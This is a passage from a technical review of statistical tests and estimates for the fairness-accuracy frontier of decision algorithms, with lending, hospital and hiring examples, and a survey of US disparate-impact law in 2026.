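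The third method estimates the distance from an algorithm to the fairest point on the frontier, the one with the smallest gap. In the example, this point is (0.300, 0.300), and the current rule is 0.064 away from it. The method first tests whether the feasible set contains any pair of equal errors, because the location of the fairest point depends on this. When error means the share of wrong decisions, such a pair always exists, since a coin toss gives both groups an error of 1/2. The test matters for other losses, such as those that weight a missed diagnosis more heavily than a false alarm.

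A large distance from the fairest point does not prove that a better alternative exists. For example, the cut-off of 0.4 is on the frontier but 0.025 from the fairest point, and moving to that point would raise group 0's error.

### Testing a specific alternative

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, avoid estimating the frontier. Their null hypothesis is that no permissible algorithm improves accuracy for both groups and fairness by specified percentages. To reject it, an analyst needs to find only one that does:

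1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for a candidate, by any method.
3. On the test set, determine whether the candidate's improvements over the existing algorithm are jointly significant, using the bootstrap to calculate the critical values.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and reject the null hypothesis if the median p-value is below half the desired significance level.

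The separate test set guards against candidates that did well on the training set by chance. But with a single split, the result depends on which people landed in each half, and an analyst who wants to reject could keep splitting until a favorable p-value appears. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false rejection 64 percent of the time. The figure would be different for splits of the same data, which aren't independent, but the analyst would still have a reason to keep splitting. Auerbach and colleagues model this as a game between a policymaker who sets the procedure and an analyst who chooses which result to report, and prove that combining p-values makes false rejections less likely than relying on one split.

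To keep the false positive rate at or below 5 percent, the median p-value across splits can be compared with 0.025 instead of 0.05. If no improvement exists, on average at most 2.5 percent of splits give a p-value below 0.025. The median is below 0.025 only if at least half of the splits give such a p-value, which can happen in at most 2.5/50 = 5 percent of samples.

The procedure works with almost any restriction on the candidate rules, such as a fixed number of places in a hospital program or a lender's requirement that approval never become less likely as income rises. It also allows different measures for accuracy and fairness. Liu and Molinari's tests describe the whole frontier, but the 2024 version uses one loss for both and compares the existing algorithm with every rule that its inputs allow, including rules the hospital or lender could not adopt.

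The specified percentages help separate a trivial improvement from a useful one. The distinction matters legally because American federal appeals courts disagree about whether the size of a disparity is relevant in employment cases. According to a 2017 review that Auerbach and colleagues cite, six circuits endorsed considering size and three opposed it.

A failure to reject is harder to interpret. A company could search with a poor method, find nothing and present the result as proof that its algorithm can't be improved. As the data grow, the probability that the test detects an existing improvement approaches 1 only if the search method finds such an improvement.

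Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital algorithm that selects patients for intensive care management. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the algorithm predicted medical costs rather than health, which disadvantaged Black patients because hospitals spent less on their care than on that of equally sick White patients. The test rejected the hypothesis that accuracy and fairness could not both improve. Fairness could improve greatly without any loss of accuracy, but the team could not establish that accuracy could improve greatly without a loss of fairness. Liu and Molinari also studied algorithms for hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate.

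These results are good evidence that a deployed algorithm can be well inside the frontier. They are weaker evidence about the trade-off for a developer who has already optimized the right target, because an algorithm trained to predict the wrong outcome has unusually large room for improvement.

### How much data the tests need

These guarantees are all asymptotic. They describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, but don't give a sample size at which the error rates become correct. Hou and Zhang's safety margin, by contrast, holds for the developer's own sample. Liu and Molinari use simulations to check their methods in finite samples, and the lender's case shows why such checks are necessary.

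With 1,000 people per group, the test of whether to ban the use of group identity would detect the harm of a ban in only about one sample in five at the 5 percent level, even if the analyst already knew each group's best cut-off. The usual normal approximation gives a rate of nearly one in two, which is too high because the statistic multiplies two noisy differences, each only about one and a half standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 people per group, the test would almost always detect the harm.

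The next table shows the chance of confirming each benefit of raising the lender's cut-off from 0.3 to 0.4. These chances are for a single split and a separate one-sided test of each benefit at the 2.5 percent level.

| People per group in the test set | Lower error in group 1 | Lower error in group 0 | Narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 12% | about 60% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 72% | over 99% |
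| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Group 0's improvement of 0.008 is the hardest to confirm, and no other cut-off would make it much easier. A plaintiff with 1,000 test cases per group would probably fail to prove that this alternative is better for both groups, even though it is. Requiring improvement for both groups protects against alternatives that help one at the other's expense, but the smaller gain then determines how much data the test needs.

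The test uses the absolute value of the gap, which biases its measure of unfairness upward when the gap is near zero, as in an audit. With 1,000 people per group, the measured gap at the cut-off of 0.5 would average 0.016. Standard bootstrap theory also fails at zero, where the absolute value has a kink, so Auerbach and colleagues had to prove a new result to show that their bootstrap is valid in large samples.

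### When some outcomes are never observed

The tests so far assume that the analyst sees everyone's true label. But a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the theory to data with labels missing in this way.

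Suppose 5 percent of outcomes are missing at every rating in the lender's data, and the observed outcomes match the repayment rates given earlier. If we know nothing about why they are missing, these people might all have repaid or all have defaulted. Group 0's error could then be between 0.285 and 0.335 under the current cut-off of 0.3, and between 0.277 and 0.327 under a cut-off of 0.4. The ranges mostly overlap, so comparing them does not show which rule is better.

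But the missing outcomes are the same under both rules. The two cut-offs treat only the applicants with ratings between 0.3 and 0.4 differently, so the other missing outcomes cancel when the rules are compared. The new rule does worst if everyone in this range with a missing outcome would have repaid, because the current decision to accept them is then correct. The table gives the benefit of a cut-off of 0.4 under that assumption.

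| Outcomes missing | Guaranteed fall in group 1's error | Guaranteed fall in group 0's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.026 | none (could rise by 0.003) |
| 20% | 0.012 | none (could rise by 0.014) |

With 5 percent of outcomes missing, the new rule is better for both groups whatever those outcomes were. With 10 percent missing, it might be worse for group 0, and this doubt would remain even with data on a million applicants. Sampling uncertainty does shrink with more data. The standard deviation of the estimated change in group 0's error is about 0.003 with 10,000 fully observed people per group and about 0.001 with 100,000. More data of the same kind narrows the confidence interval around each bound but doesn't move the bounds closer together.

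Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for the case where accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness is demographic parity. They fill in each missing outcome as if the existing algorithm had decided correctly. If the algorithm is still off the frontier, a single alternative lowers both groups' errors without widening the disparity, whatever the true outcomes were. The theorem also gives the largest improvement that can be guaranteed for both groups. If the algorithm is on the frontier under this assumption, it may truly be on the frontier, but the data don't establish that it is.

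The theorem requires some observed repayments and some observed defaults for essentially every combination of features. It therefore doesn't cover a lender that has always rejected everyone below a fixed rating. It is better suited to cases where loan officers or judges made varied decisions about similar people, even if they relied on information missing from the data.

With stronger assumptions, the frontier is point identified, meaning that unlimited data would reveal it exactly. Liu and colleagues need two conditions:

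- **Missing at random.** Among people with the same recorded attributes, those with observed outcomes must be no more or less likely to repay than the others.
- **Strict overlap.** Every kind of applicant must have a chance of being observed that stays above some fixed positive minimum.

An analyst can then weight each observed person by the inverse of the chance of observing someone like them. If the lender approved one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant counts for 20. For any choice of losses, the team combines this weighting with debiased machine learning to test for a less discriminatory alternative and to construct confidence sets that contain the frontier with a chosen probability in large samples. Under these conditions, the remaining uncertainty shrinks with more data, but slowly where approvals were rare. At an approval rate of one in 20, 10,000 applicants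 would supply only about 500 outcomes.

A lender can check overlap by counting approvals among similar applicants. It can't confirm from the data that outcomes are missing at random, because that would require the missing outcomes. If loan officers based approvals partly on an unrecorded interview, approved applicants probably repay more often than rejected applicants with the same features. The estimated frontier would then be wrong even in an unlimited sample, and the confidence set would shrink around the wrong curve. A lender could avoid relying on the assumption by approving a small random share of all applicants and recording whether they repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

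## Estimating the trade-off curve on one's own dataset

Liu and Molinari's tests assess an existing algorithm, and their guarantees hold only in large samples. A developer who is still choosing a tolerance needs the whole curve for their own data, and usually has to train a separate model for each point. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, estimate the whole curve with one network and put a confidence band around it. Their curve gives the lowest disparity that one type of model, such as a neural network with a given architecture, can reach at each level of accuracy. It may therefore be worse than the population frontier, which allows any classifier.

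### One network for every penalty

Developers usually find a point on the curve by choosing a λ and training a model to minimize its prediction loss plus λ times its disparity. Training requires a quantity that changes smoothly, so they replace the disparity in decisions with the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. With this substitution, λ only roughly equals the slope of the curve.

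Taufiq and colleagues adapt You Only Train Once, a 2020 technique in which λ is an extra input to the network. λ determines a multiplier and an offset for some of the network's intermediate values. For each batch of training examples, the program draws a new λ between 0.000001 and 10 and adjusts the network to reduce the loss for that λ. After training, the developer can enter any λ in this range and get the corresponding classifier. In theory, a large enough network trained this way performs as well as networks trained separately for each λ.

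For the Adult and COMPAS data, the model was a logistic regression, and λ only rescaled and shifted its final score. As long as the multiplier stays positive, changing λ moves a single cut-off without changing how the model ranks people. A separately trained model can also change the ranking, which may be why some separate models did better on Adult.

Training took about 105 minutes on average, compared with 67 hours for 40 separate models. The full method also requires a few separate models as a check, and training two of them reduces the speedup from about 40-fold to about 13-fold. The speedup is smaller still compared with methods that adjust a finished model, one of which took about 8 hours for 40 tolerances.

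### Upper and lower limits

Suppose the developer picks a λ, tests the classifier on calibration data that wasn't used to train the network, and measures an accuracy of 0.80 and a disparity of 0.10. Let the margins of error be 0.02 and 0.05, each with a 2.5 percent chance of failing in a given direction. With at least 95 percent confidence, the true accuracy is 0.78 or more and the true disparity is 0.15 or less. The classifier is then an example of how an accuracy of 0.78 is possible with a disparity of at most 0.15, which gives the upper limit of the band. This limit is valid even if the network is badly trained, although it will be higher.

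The lower limit is harder to estimate because some other model might have the same accuracy as the network and much less disparity. The same data show, again with 95 percent confidence, that the network's true accuracy is at most 0.82 and its true disparity is at least 0.05. Let Δ be the network's disparity minus the lowest disparity possible at its accuracy. The lower limit at an accuracy of 0.82 is then 0.05 − Δ, but Δ is unknown.

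Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ by training a few separate models with random values of λ and taking the largest amount by which any of them beats the network on the calibration data. With two extra models, this lowered the limit for 2 of their 12 curves, both on Adult. There, the adjustment reduced the share of separately trained models that fell below the band from 54 percent to zero for equalized odds and from 25 percent to zero for demographic parity. The reported results for equalized odds on COMPAS are inconsistent. In one table, 80 percent of the separate models fall below the band with or without the adjustment, but the accompanying text describes the network as better than those models.

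The extra models have the same design and loss function as the network, so they may share its weaknesses, and Δ could be larger than any gap they reveal. The lower limit is therefore a reasonable estimate, without the guarantee that the upper limit has.

There is also a theorem that Δ shrinks toward zero as the training set grows, at best in proportion to 1/√n. It applies to the model with the lowest training disparity at a given training accuracy, which ordinary training may not find. It also assumes a fixed limit on how much the lowest possible disparity rises per unit of accuracy. In the two-group example from the start, that rise is 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so the assumption fails near the unconstrained classifier.

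### How wide the band is

The experiments used CelebA and Jigsaw as well as Adult and COMPAS. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to detect whether they are smiling. Jigsaw contains online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones, with groups defined by the gender that a comment mentions. Taufiq and colleagues set aside 10 percent of each dataset for calibration.

Hoeffding's inequality, one of their four ways to calculate the margins, holds at any sample size. For accuracy, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the failure probability. For disparity, they pair each person in the smaller group with someone from the larger one. The difference between the two decisions can be −1, 0 or 1, so the margin for n pairs is twice the accuracy margin for n cases. The table applies these formulas with δ = 0.05 and two equal groups.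 The last column gives the usual normal approximation when about half of each group is accepted.

| Dataset | Total cases | Calibration cases | Accuracy margin | Disparity margin | Disparity margin, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 617 | 0.055 | 0.155 | 0.079 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 4,884 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Jigsaw | 107,106 | 10,711 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
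| CelebA | 202,599 | 20,260 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

The margin applies on each side, so the band is at least twice as wide as the margin. Groups of unequal size widen it further. In the Adult dataset, only a third of the people are women, so pairing leaves out half the men and the margin rises to about 0.067.

The margin on accuracy can matter more than the margin on disparity. In the two-group example, the whole frontier lies between accuracies of 0.700 and 0.7125. With 1,000 calibration cases per group, the accuracy margin is 0.030, more than twice the width of that range. From a classifier on the frontier with an accuracy of 0.708 and a disparity of 0.10, we could conclude only that an accuracy of 0.678 is possible with a disparity of at most 0.186. That accuracy is lower than the 0.700 of the exact parity rule. The band is most useful where fairness lowers accuracy a lot.

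The 95 percent guarantee also covers only one λ at a time. To cover 40 values of λ at once, a developer could replace ln(2/δ) with ln(80/δ), which makes the margins 41 percent wider.

Taufiq and colleagues found that every method except Hoeffding's gave informative bands with as few as 500 calibration cases on COMPAS and 1,000 on the other datasets. On artificial data with a known trade-off curve and 2,000 calibration cases, all four bands contained the curve.

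Records of group membership are often scarcer than other data. In another experiment, only 50 calibration cases included the person's group, and 2,000 or 2,500 did not. When a model guessed the missing groups with less than 90 percent accuracy, the bands were in the wrong place. The team corrected this by using the 50 complete cases to estimate how much the guesses distorted the disparity. The corrected bands were wider but contained the measured curves.

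### Comparing a model with the band

If a model is above the band, another model of the same type can probably match its accuracy with less disparity. If it is within the band, sampling error could explain its apparent distance from the curve. Being within the band doesn't show that the model is optimal, especially when the band is wide. Models should rarely fall below the band. If many do, Δ is probably too small.

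The accuracy and disparity of the model being compared are also measured with error. A stricter check therefore uses the model's highest plausible accuracy and lowest plausible disparity, and counts the model as worse only if that point is still above the band. The combined confidence is then 90 percent. The table shows how often existing methods were above the band, averaged over datasets and fairness measures.

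| Method | Above the band as measured | Above the band in the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Adjusting a finished model | 35% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| Kernel density penalty | 3% | 0% |
| Separate models with the network's own penalty | 2% | 2% |

For adversarial training, more than half of the apparent failures could be due to measurement error. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The reductions method was above the band in 83 to 90 percent of cases on Adult, but in only 17 to 30 percent on COMPAS, where the band is much wider.

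The curves also differed between datasets. Near-zero disparity was much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS, and on CelebA disparity rose sharply once accuracy passed 90 percent. Taufiq and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't apply the same tolerance to every dataset. But there may still be good legal or ethical reasons for a strict tolerance, even when a steep curve shows that it would greatly reduce accuracy.

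### A curve from soft labels alone

Sharma and colleagues estimate the population frontier for group-aware classifiers without features and without training a classifier. They need only each person's group and soft label c, which is the probability that the person's true label is positive. If the soft labels are exact, they are the values of the score function η. The data are split at random into two parts:

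1. On the first part, estimate the groups' shares of the population, or for equal opportunity the shares who belong to each group and have a positive label. Put these into the threshold formulas with a chosen λ.
2. On the second part, apply the thresholds and calculate the disparity. Estimate the error by averaging 1 − 2c over everyone, counting rejected people as zero, and adding the average soft label from the first part.

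The formula counts each acceptance as 1 − c expected mistakes and each rejection as c. Soft labels can make the estimate much more precise, because the actual outcomes no longer add noise. In the two-group example, estimating the unconstrained error from 500 people with ordinary labels gives a standard deviation of 0.020. Scoring each of 500 people by 1 − c or c would reduce this to 0.006. The published formula loses most of that gain, giving 0.017 with 500 people in each part, because it takes the average soft label from different people.

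The split introduces some bias, because the thresholds come from estimated shares. For demographic parity, with N people in the first part and a group that makes up a share p of the population, the bias in that group's threshold is at most

(λ/p)√((1 − p)/(pN)) + 2e^(−p²N/2).

For a group with a 10 percent share, 1,000 soft labels and λ = 0.036, the bound on the bias is 0.048. The actual bias is about 0.002, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, whereas the bound adds them up. The bias in the estimated error is at most proportional to λL/√N, where L is the highest density of scores in either group. The bound for disparity has the same term plus one proportional to 1/√M, where M is the size of the second part. Near parity, part of this second term reflects actual bias. The estimator ignores the sign of the disparity, which pushes the estimate upward, as in an audit.

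The theorems' sample-size requirements are very conservative. The theorems require about 860,000 people in the second part alone to get the error within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, but about 5,600 in each part would be enough in the two-group example.

### When a model supplies the soft labels

These estimates assume exact soft labels, which lenders and courts almost never have. Sharma and colleagues used probabilities from a logistic regression in their test on the Adult dataset. The estimated curve was below those of nearly all competing methods, as a true limit should be, but an overconfident model would also produce a low curve. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to people whose true probability is 0.7, the estimated unavoidable error for them is 0.10 instead of 0.30. The result on artificial data is stronger evidence because the exact probabilities were known.

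Soft labels are calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the people with a soft label of 0.7 have a positive label. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that even perfectly calibrated soft labels can give a badly wrong estimate of the lowest possible error. Suppose a model in the two-group example uses only group membership and gives everyone in group 1 a soft label of 0.6 and everyone in group 0 a soft label of 0.4. These labels are perfectly calibrated within each group, but the estimated lowest error is 0.40 and the true one is 0.2875.

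The earlier model that scrambled the scores of a random fifth of each group produces scores with the same distribution as the true ones, so the estimator happens to give the correct error of 0.2875. Calibrating the scores perfectly raises the estimate to 0.324, which is the lowest error anyone can reach with them. A better model could achieve a lower error. A curve from calibrated scores therefore shows the limit for classifiers that use those scores, which may not be the population frontier.

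Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration, which adjusts scores without reversing their order, gives the right answer in large samples under a further assumption. It suits errors that keep people in the right order, such as underrating everyone in a group by 0.05, but it can't fix an incorrect ranking. Sharma and colleagues leave noisy soft labels of this kind to future work.

Soft labels can also come from people. In the image dataset CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labeled each image, and the soft label is the average of their answers. As with the plug-in estimate of the group-error frontier, sampling error makes the estimated error too low, by about 0.06 when opinion on an image is evenly divided. This bias shrinks with more answers per image, and Ushio and colleagues show that it shrinks faster when the two classes are easier to tell apart.

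### Fixed points on the curve

The guarantees for the soft-label estimator hold for a λ chosen in advance. The algorithm instead searches for λ by repeated halving. For parity in the two-group example, it starts with a range from 0 to 0.5 and tries 0.25, which overcorrects. It then tries 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.094, where the disparity is 0.016, and stops there if the tolerance is 0.02. (The printed algorithm moves λ the wrong way after each step, almost certainly by mistake, since a higher λ lowers the disparity.)

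Each new λ depends on the disparity estimated at the previous one, so the search tends to stop where the disparity looks small by chance. A guarantee for a single λ chosen in advance doesn't account for this. Adding up the failure probabilities of the visited points doesn't either, because the sample determines which points are visited.

Sharma and colleagues suggest either fixing a grid of λ values beforehand, so that adding up the failure probabilities is valid, or proving a bound that holds for all λ at once. They expect such a bound to exist because only λ varies. This seems right, since Hou and Zhang's safety margin already covers every λ in a similar family of rules.

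### How much better training could remove

A model's distance from the population frontier has several parts. Suppose that at some disparity the lowest possible error is 0.30, the best linear model has an error of 0.31, and the developer's linear model has an error of 0.33. Better training or more data could remove 0.02 of the gap, but removing the other 0.01 requires a more flexible model. The band can reveal only the 0.02 part. Wang and colleagues count both parts as epistemic discrimination.

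Measuring the trade-off requires an estimate of the frontier that doesn't depend on any trained classifier. The procedure first finds the true and false positive rates for each group that would give the highest accuracy within the fairness tolerance. It then checks whether any classifier could produce those rates from the available features. If not, it adds a constraint that rules the rates out, and repeats up to 20 times. Without these checks, the estimated accuracy was close to 100 percent at every tolerance. The procedure gives an upper limit on accuracy, and existing classifiers give a lower limit, so when the two are close, both must be near the frontier.

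The two limits were close on Adult, COMPAS, German credit data, and a survey of high school students with four racial groups and five levels of mathematics scores. The reductions method was one of the two best methods. Wang and colleagues conclude that inventing new methods for these datasets brings diminishing returns.

The team tested on the training data, so this conclusion is about optimization, not about learning from a sample. On the 1,000 people in the German credit data, a flexible classifier can partly memorize the labels, and a limit calculated from the same people includes the accuracy gained that way. The limit also depends on the inputs. For Adult, the team used six features, with ages and working hours grouped into bands, and more detailed features could raise the limit.

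Classifiers have more room for improvement on held-out data. In Taufiq and colleagues' experiments on Adult, the reductions method was nearly always above the band, but the kernel density method was above it at most 4 percent of the time. Some of the distance on held-out data therefore depended on the method, and a developer could have removed that part without collecting more data. The two studies used different models and features, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from sampling error.

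### Choosing the best points on a test set

Researchers often train many models, plot each one's test accuracy and disparity, and draw the frontier through the best points. This makes the frontier look better than it is, because the best points scored well partly by chance.

Suppose a developer trains 40 models for the two-group example. Each has a true disparity of 0.10 and a true accuracy of 0.700, below the population frontier of 0.708. They differ only on the fifth of people closest to the thresholds, whom each model classifies more or less at random. On a test set with 1,000 people from each group, the most accurate of the 40 will have a measured accuracy of about 0.711 on average, so it will seem to beat the frontier. The model with the lowest measured disparity will show about 0.078 instead of 0.10. With 200 test cases in total, the best measured accuracy would be too high by 0.034,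 and with 20,000 by 0.003.

A single network has the same problem if the developer picks the test set that makes it look best. Taufiq and colleagues tested one network on two random halves of 2,000 COMPAS cases. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one half gave a clearly worse curve than the other, although the classifiers were identical.

To avoid this bias, developers can choose the points on one set of data and report their accuracy and disparity on another. The chosen models will usually look worse on the second set, and some will no longer be on the frontier. The same precaution applies to a company that retrains a model many times in search of a less discriminatory version. It is difficult with a small dataset, because training, choosing and measuring each require separate data. If 1,000 people were divided equally among the three, the final measurement of disparity would have a standard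 deviation of about 0.05, even if the groups being compared were the same size.

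## Searching retrained models for a less discriminatory one

A company that trains the same kind of model many times can deploy the version with the lowest disparity. American law on disparate impact may give it a reason to do so, because a plaintiff in such a case doesn't have to prove that the company meant to discriminate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe three steps:

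1. The plaintiff shows that a practice, such as a credit-scoring model, leads to unequal approval rates for protected groups.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business goal, for instance by predicting defaults.
3. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative that serves the goal equally well.

For a predictive model, the second and third steps usually depend on accuracy, and disparity means demographic disparity. Some legal scholars and regulators have argued that companies should search for alternatives themselves, before anyone sues.

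### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since a presidential order of April 2025, but they can't repeal the statutes.

The change has gone furthest in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, effective July 21, 2026. The test had been in the rules since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

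The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the federal housing department, HUD, proposed deleting its regulations on such claims. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that this would remove the department's test for who has to prove what and leave that question to the courts.

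Disparate-impact liability in employment is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on this liability are unconstitutional. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and doesn't change the statute. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda listed November 2026 as the projected date for the final withdrawal of its guidelines on hiring tests. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII still covers AI hiring screens.

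States may fill part of the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, according to the fair housing organization NFHA (2026).

### Why disparity varies more than accuracy

Two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same model, because the developer may redraw the training sample and the training program makes random choices, such as the order in which it processes examples. Cooper and colleagues found that such changes can reverse many individual decisions. Researchers call the existence of many different but similarly accurate models "model multiplicity".

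The earlier two-group example shows why disparity is sensitive to these changes. Suppose retraining varies each group's effective threshold independently around its best value of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.03. About 95 percent of the models then have a disparity between 0.15 and 0.35, while the average error rises by only 0.001. Reversing decisions about people near the threshold adds few mistakes, but each reversal changes the group's approval rate as much as reversing any other decision would.

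No model in this example has both the lowest possible error and a disparity below 0.25. A search can reduce disparity here only if the company accepts a tiny loss of accuracy, or if its current model is off the population frontier.

### When may a company stop?

Skeptics object that such a search has no natural end, since one more training run might always find a model with less disparity. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a financial services blog's 2022 complaint that nobody had proposed any limits. Regulators had not settled the matter either. In 2020 HUD said companies need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, and in 2023 it said some added cost doesn't rule an alternative out.

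Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule: the company should keep training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth at least the cost of the next run. For example, if a run costs $1,000 and the company values each percentage point of reduction at $10,000, it should continue while it expects the next model to lower disparity by at least 0.1 percentage points. Every candidate model must already be accurate enough for the business.

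The expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The company knows neither number, so the method puts an upper bound on each. The improvement can't exceed the lowest disparity found so far, because that would already bring disparity to zero. As for the chance, with probability at least 1 − δ it never exceeds

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

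after any number of models t from 2 upward. The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes that the lowest disparity so far is 0.03.

| Models trained | Average chance that the next is better | Upper bound on that chance | Upper bound on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 44% | 0.013 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 11% | 0.0034 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.0003 |

The second column follows from symmetry, since each of 61 models is equally likely to be the best. The bound is higher because the first 60 models may have been unusually bad, and because it has to hold at every stopping point. A company that committed in advance to exactly 60 models could use a bound of 4.9 percent. A company that uses the higher bound can look at the results after every run and decide whether to go on. With a threshold of 0.001, the company in the example could stop after about 250 models.

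Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. For example, if better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the average improvement is at most half the lowest disparity, which halves the bound on the gain.

A developer can use the bound to show a court or a compliance team that more runs of the same training procedure are unlikely to help much. The bound doesn't cover using different features, predicting a different target or training under a fairness constraint.

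### The lowest observed disparity is too low

Suppose a company trains 60 models that all have a true disparity of 0.10. It tests each on a separate sample of 500 people per group, with acceptance rates near one half. Each observed disparity has a standard deviation of 0.032. The lowest of the 60 observed disparities will on average be about 0.03, which is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. The company seems to have removed 70 percent of the disparity, but the true disparity of that model is still 0.10.

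As with an empirical frontier, a fresh test sample corrects this. On 500 new people per group, the chosen model's disparity averages 0.10 and is 0.03 or less in only about one in 70 samples. The company has to report the new figure whatever it is, because if it moves on to the next candidate whenever the result is disappointing, it is selecting on the new sample too.

Retrained models usually differ in true disparity, so choosing the one with the lowest observed disparity brings some real improvement. The next table covers hypothetical models whose true disparities are normally distributed around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The lowest true disparity among 60 such models is 0.065 on average.

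| People per group in each test | Lowest observed disparity | True disparity of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.019 | 0.085 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
| 50,000 | 0.064 | 0.066 |

With 500 people per group, the company gets less than half of the available improvement and believes it has more than twice as much as exists. (If it tests all the models on the same people, the bias is smaller, because the models agree about most of them. But any peculiarity of that sample then affects every model.)

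The stopping rule doesn't remove this error. In the example where every model has a true disparity of 0.10, the bound after 60 models is 0.0034, which is correct because another run can't lower the true disparity at all. But a reader could easily mistake the certificate for evidence that the deployed model's disparity is about 0.03.

To apply their bound to observed disparities, Hays and colleagues must assume that the selection effect does not shrink, on average, as the search continues. The selection effect is the amount by which the best model's true disparity exceeds its observed one. If it shrank, true disparity could fall faster than observed disparity, and a bound on observed gains would not hold for true gains. The assumption holds in the table's example. With 500 people per group, each further fall in observed disparity brings a fall in true disparity only 18 percent as large.

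The printed inequality requires that the effect not grow, which is the opposite of the description in words, and the proof fails with that sign. The description is right, so the printed sign is probably a slip. But the plots that check the assumption are also defined with that sign, so it is hard to tell whether they support the assumption.

### Experiments on credit and housing data

Hays and colleagues used the Adult dataset, Alabama census data on employment status, and New York mortgage applications from 2017. They compared selection rates for White and non-White people. To know the true disparities, they treated each full dataset as the population and drew samples of 3,000 people from it. For each combination of dataset and model type, they trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples.

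Disparity often differed by about 20 percentage points between the most and least equal models, while accuracy differed by less than five points in almost every combination. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the lowest disparity could reduce accuracy by about five points.

A company would see much less than the full 20-point spread, which is the gap between the extremes of 225,000 models trained on 45 different samples. A company usually has one sample and trains far fewer models. In eight of the nine combinations, true disparity had a standard deviation of only 0.010 to 0.021. If these disparities are roughly normally distributed, the best of 60 models would have a disparity 0.02 to 0.05 below the average, but the company would have to identify that model to benefit from it.

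True gains also shrank quickly. After about 60 models, each further model lowered disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several combinations the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models.

The expected gain from training another model becomes small long before the company can certify that it is small. Hays and colleagues report that their rule generally overshot the ideal stopping point by tens of models, and by more for logistic regression and the mortgage data. On the mortgage data, gradient boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had an average disparity of 0.194 and a standard deviation of 0.013. If disparities were normally distributed and measured exactly, the expected gain from another model would fall below 0.001 after about seven models, but the company would need about 1,500 to certify this under the rule.

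When the true disparities were known, the guarantee failed in fewer than 10 of 225,000 simulated searches for each combination. With observed disparities, the failure rate was much higher than the permitted 5 percent. It was 38 percent for random forests on the employment data, and 48 percent when the researchers trained them with Fairlearn, a software package that limits disparity during training. These figures are probably too low, since the simulations stopped after 100 models.

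Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to violations of their assumption, which they consider an artifact of drawing from a fixed pool of 5,000 models. That may be part of the explanation, but failures were most common where average disparity was closest to zero, and almost absent on the mortgage data, where it was highest. The bound is proportional to the lowest observed disparity, so one lucky test result near zero can make it far too small. A company with a small test set therefore shouldn't rely on the 95 percent figure.

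### Which pairs of accuracy and disparity are possible?

A company may reply to a plaintiff that any model with less disparity would be less accurate. Laufer and colleagues examine this defense by asking which combinations could exist at all. They measure a classifier's usefulness as its true positive rate minus v times its false positive rate, where v is the relative harm of a false positive. If group 1 has the larger share of positive labels, a classifier with zero disparity and at least the same usefulness exists exactly when the company's own classifier scores no more than

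1 − min(n1/n₊, v·n0/n₋) × (difference in the groups' shares of positive labels).

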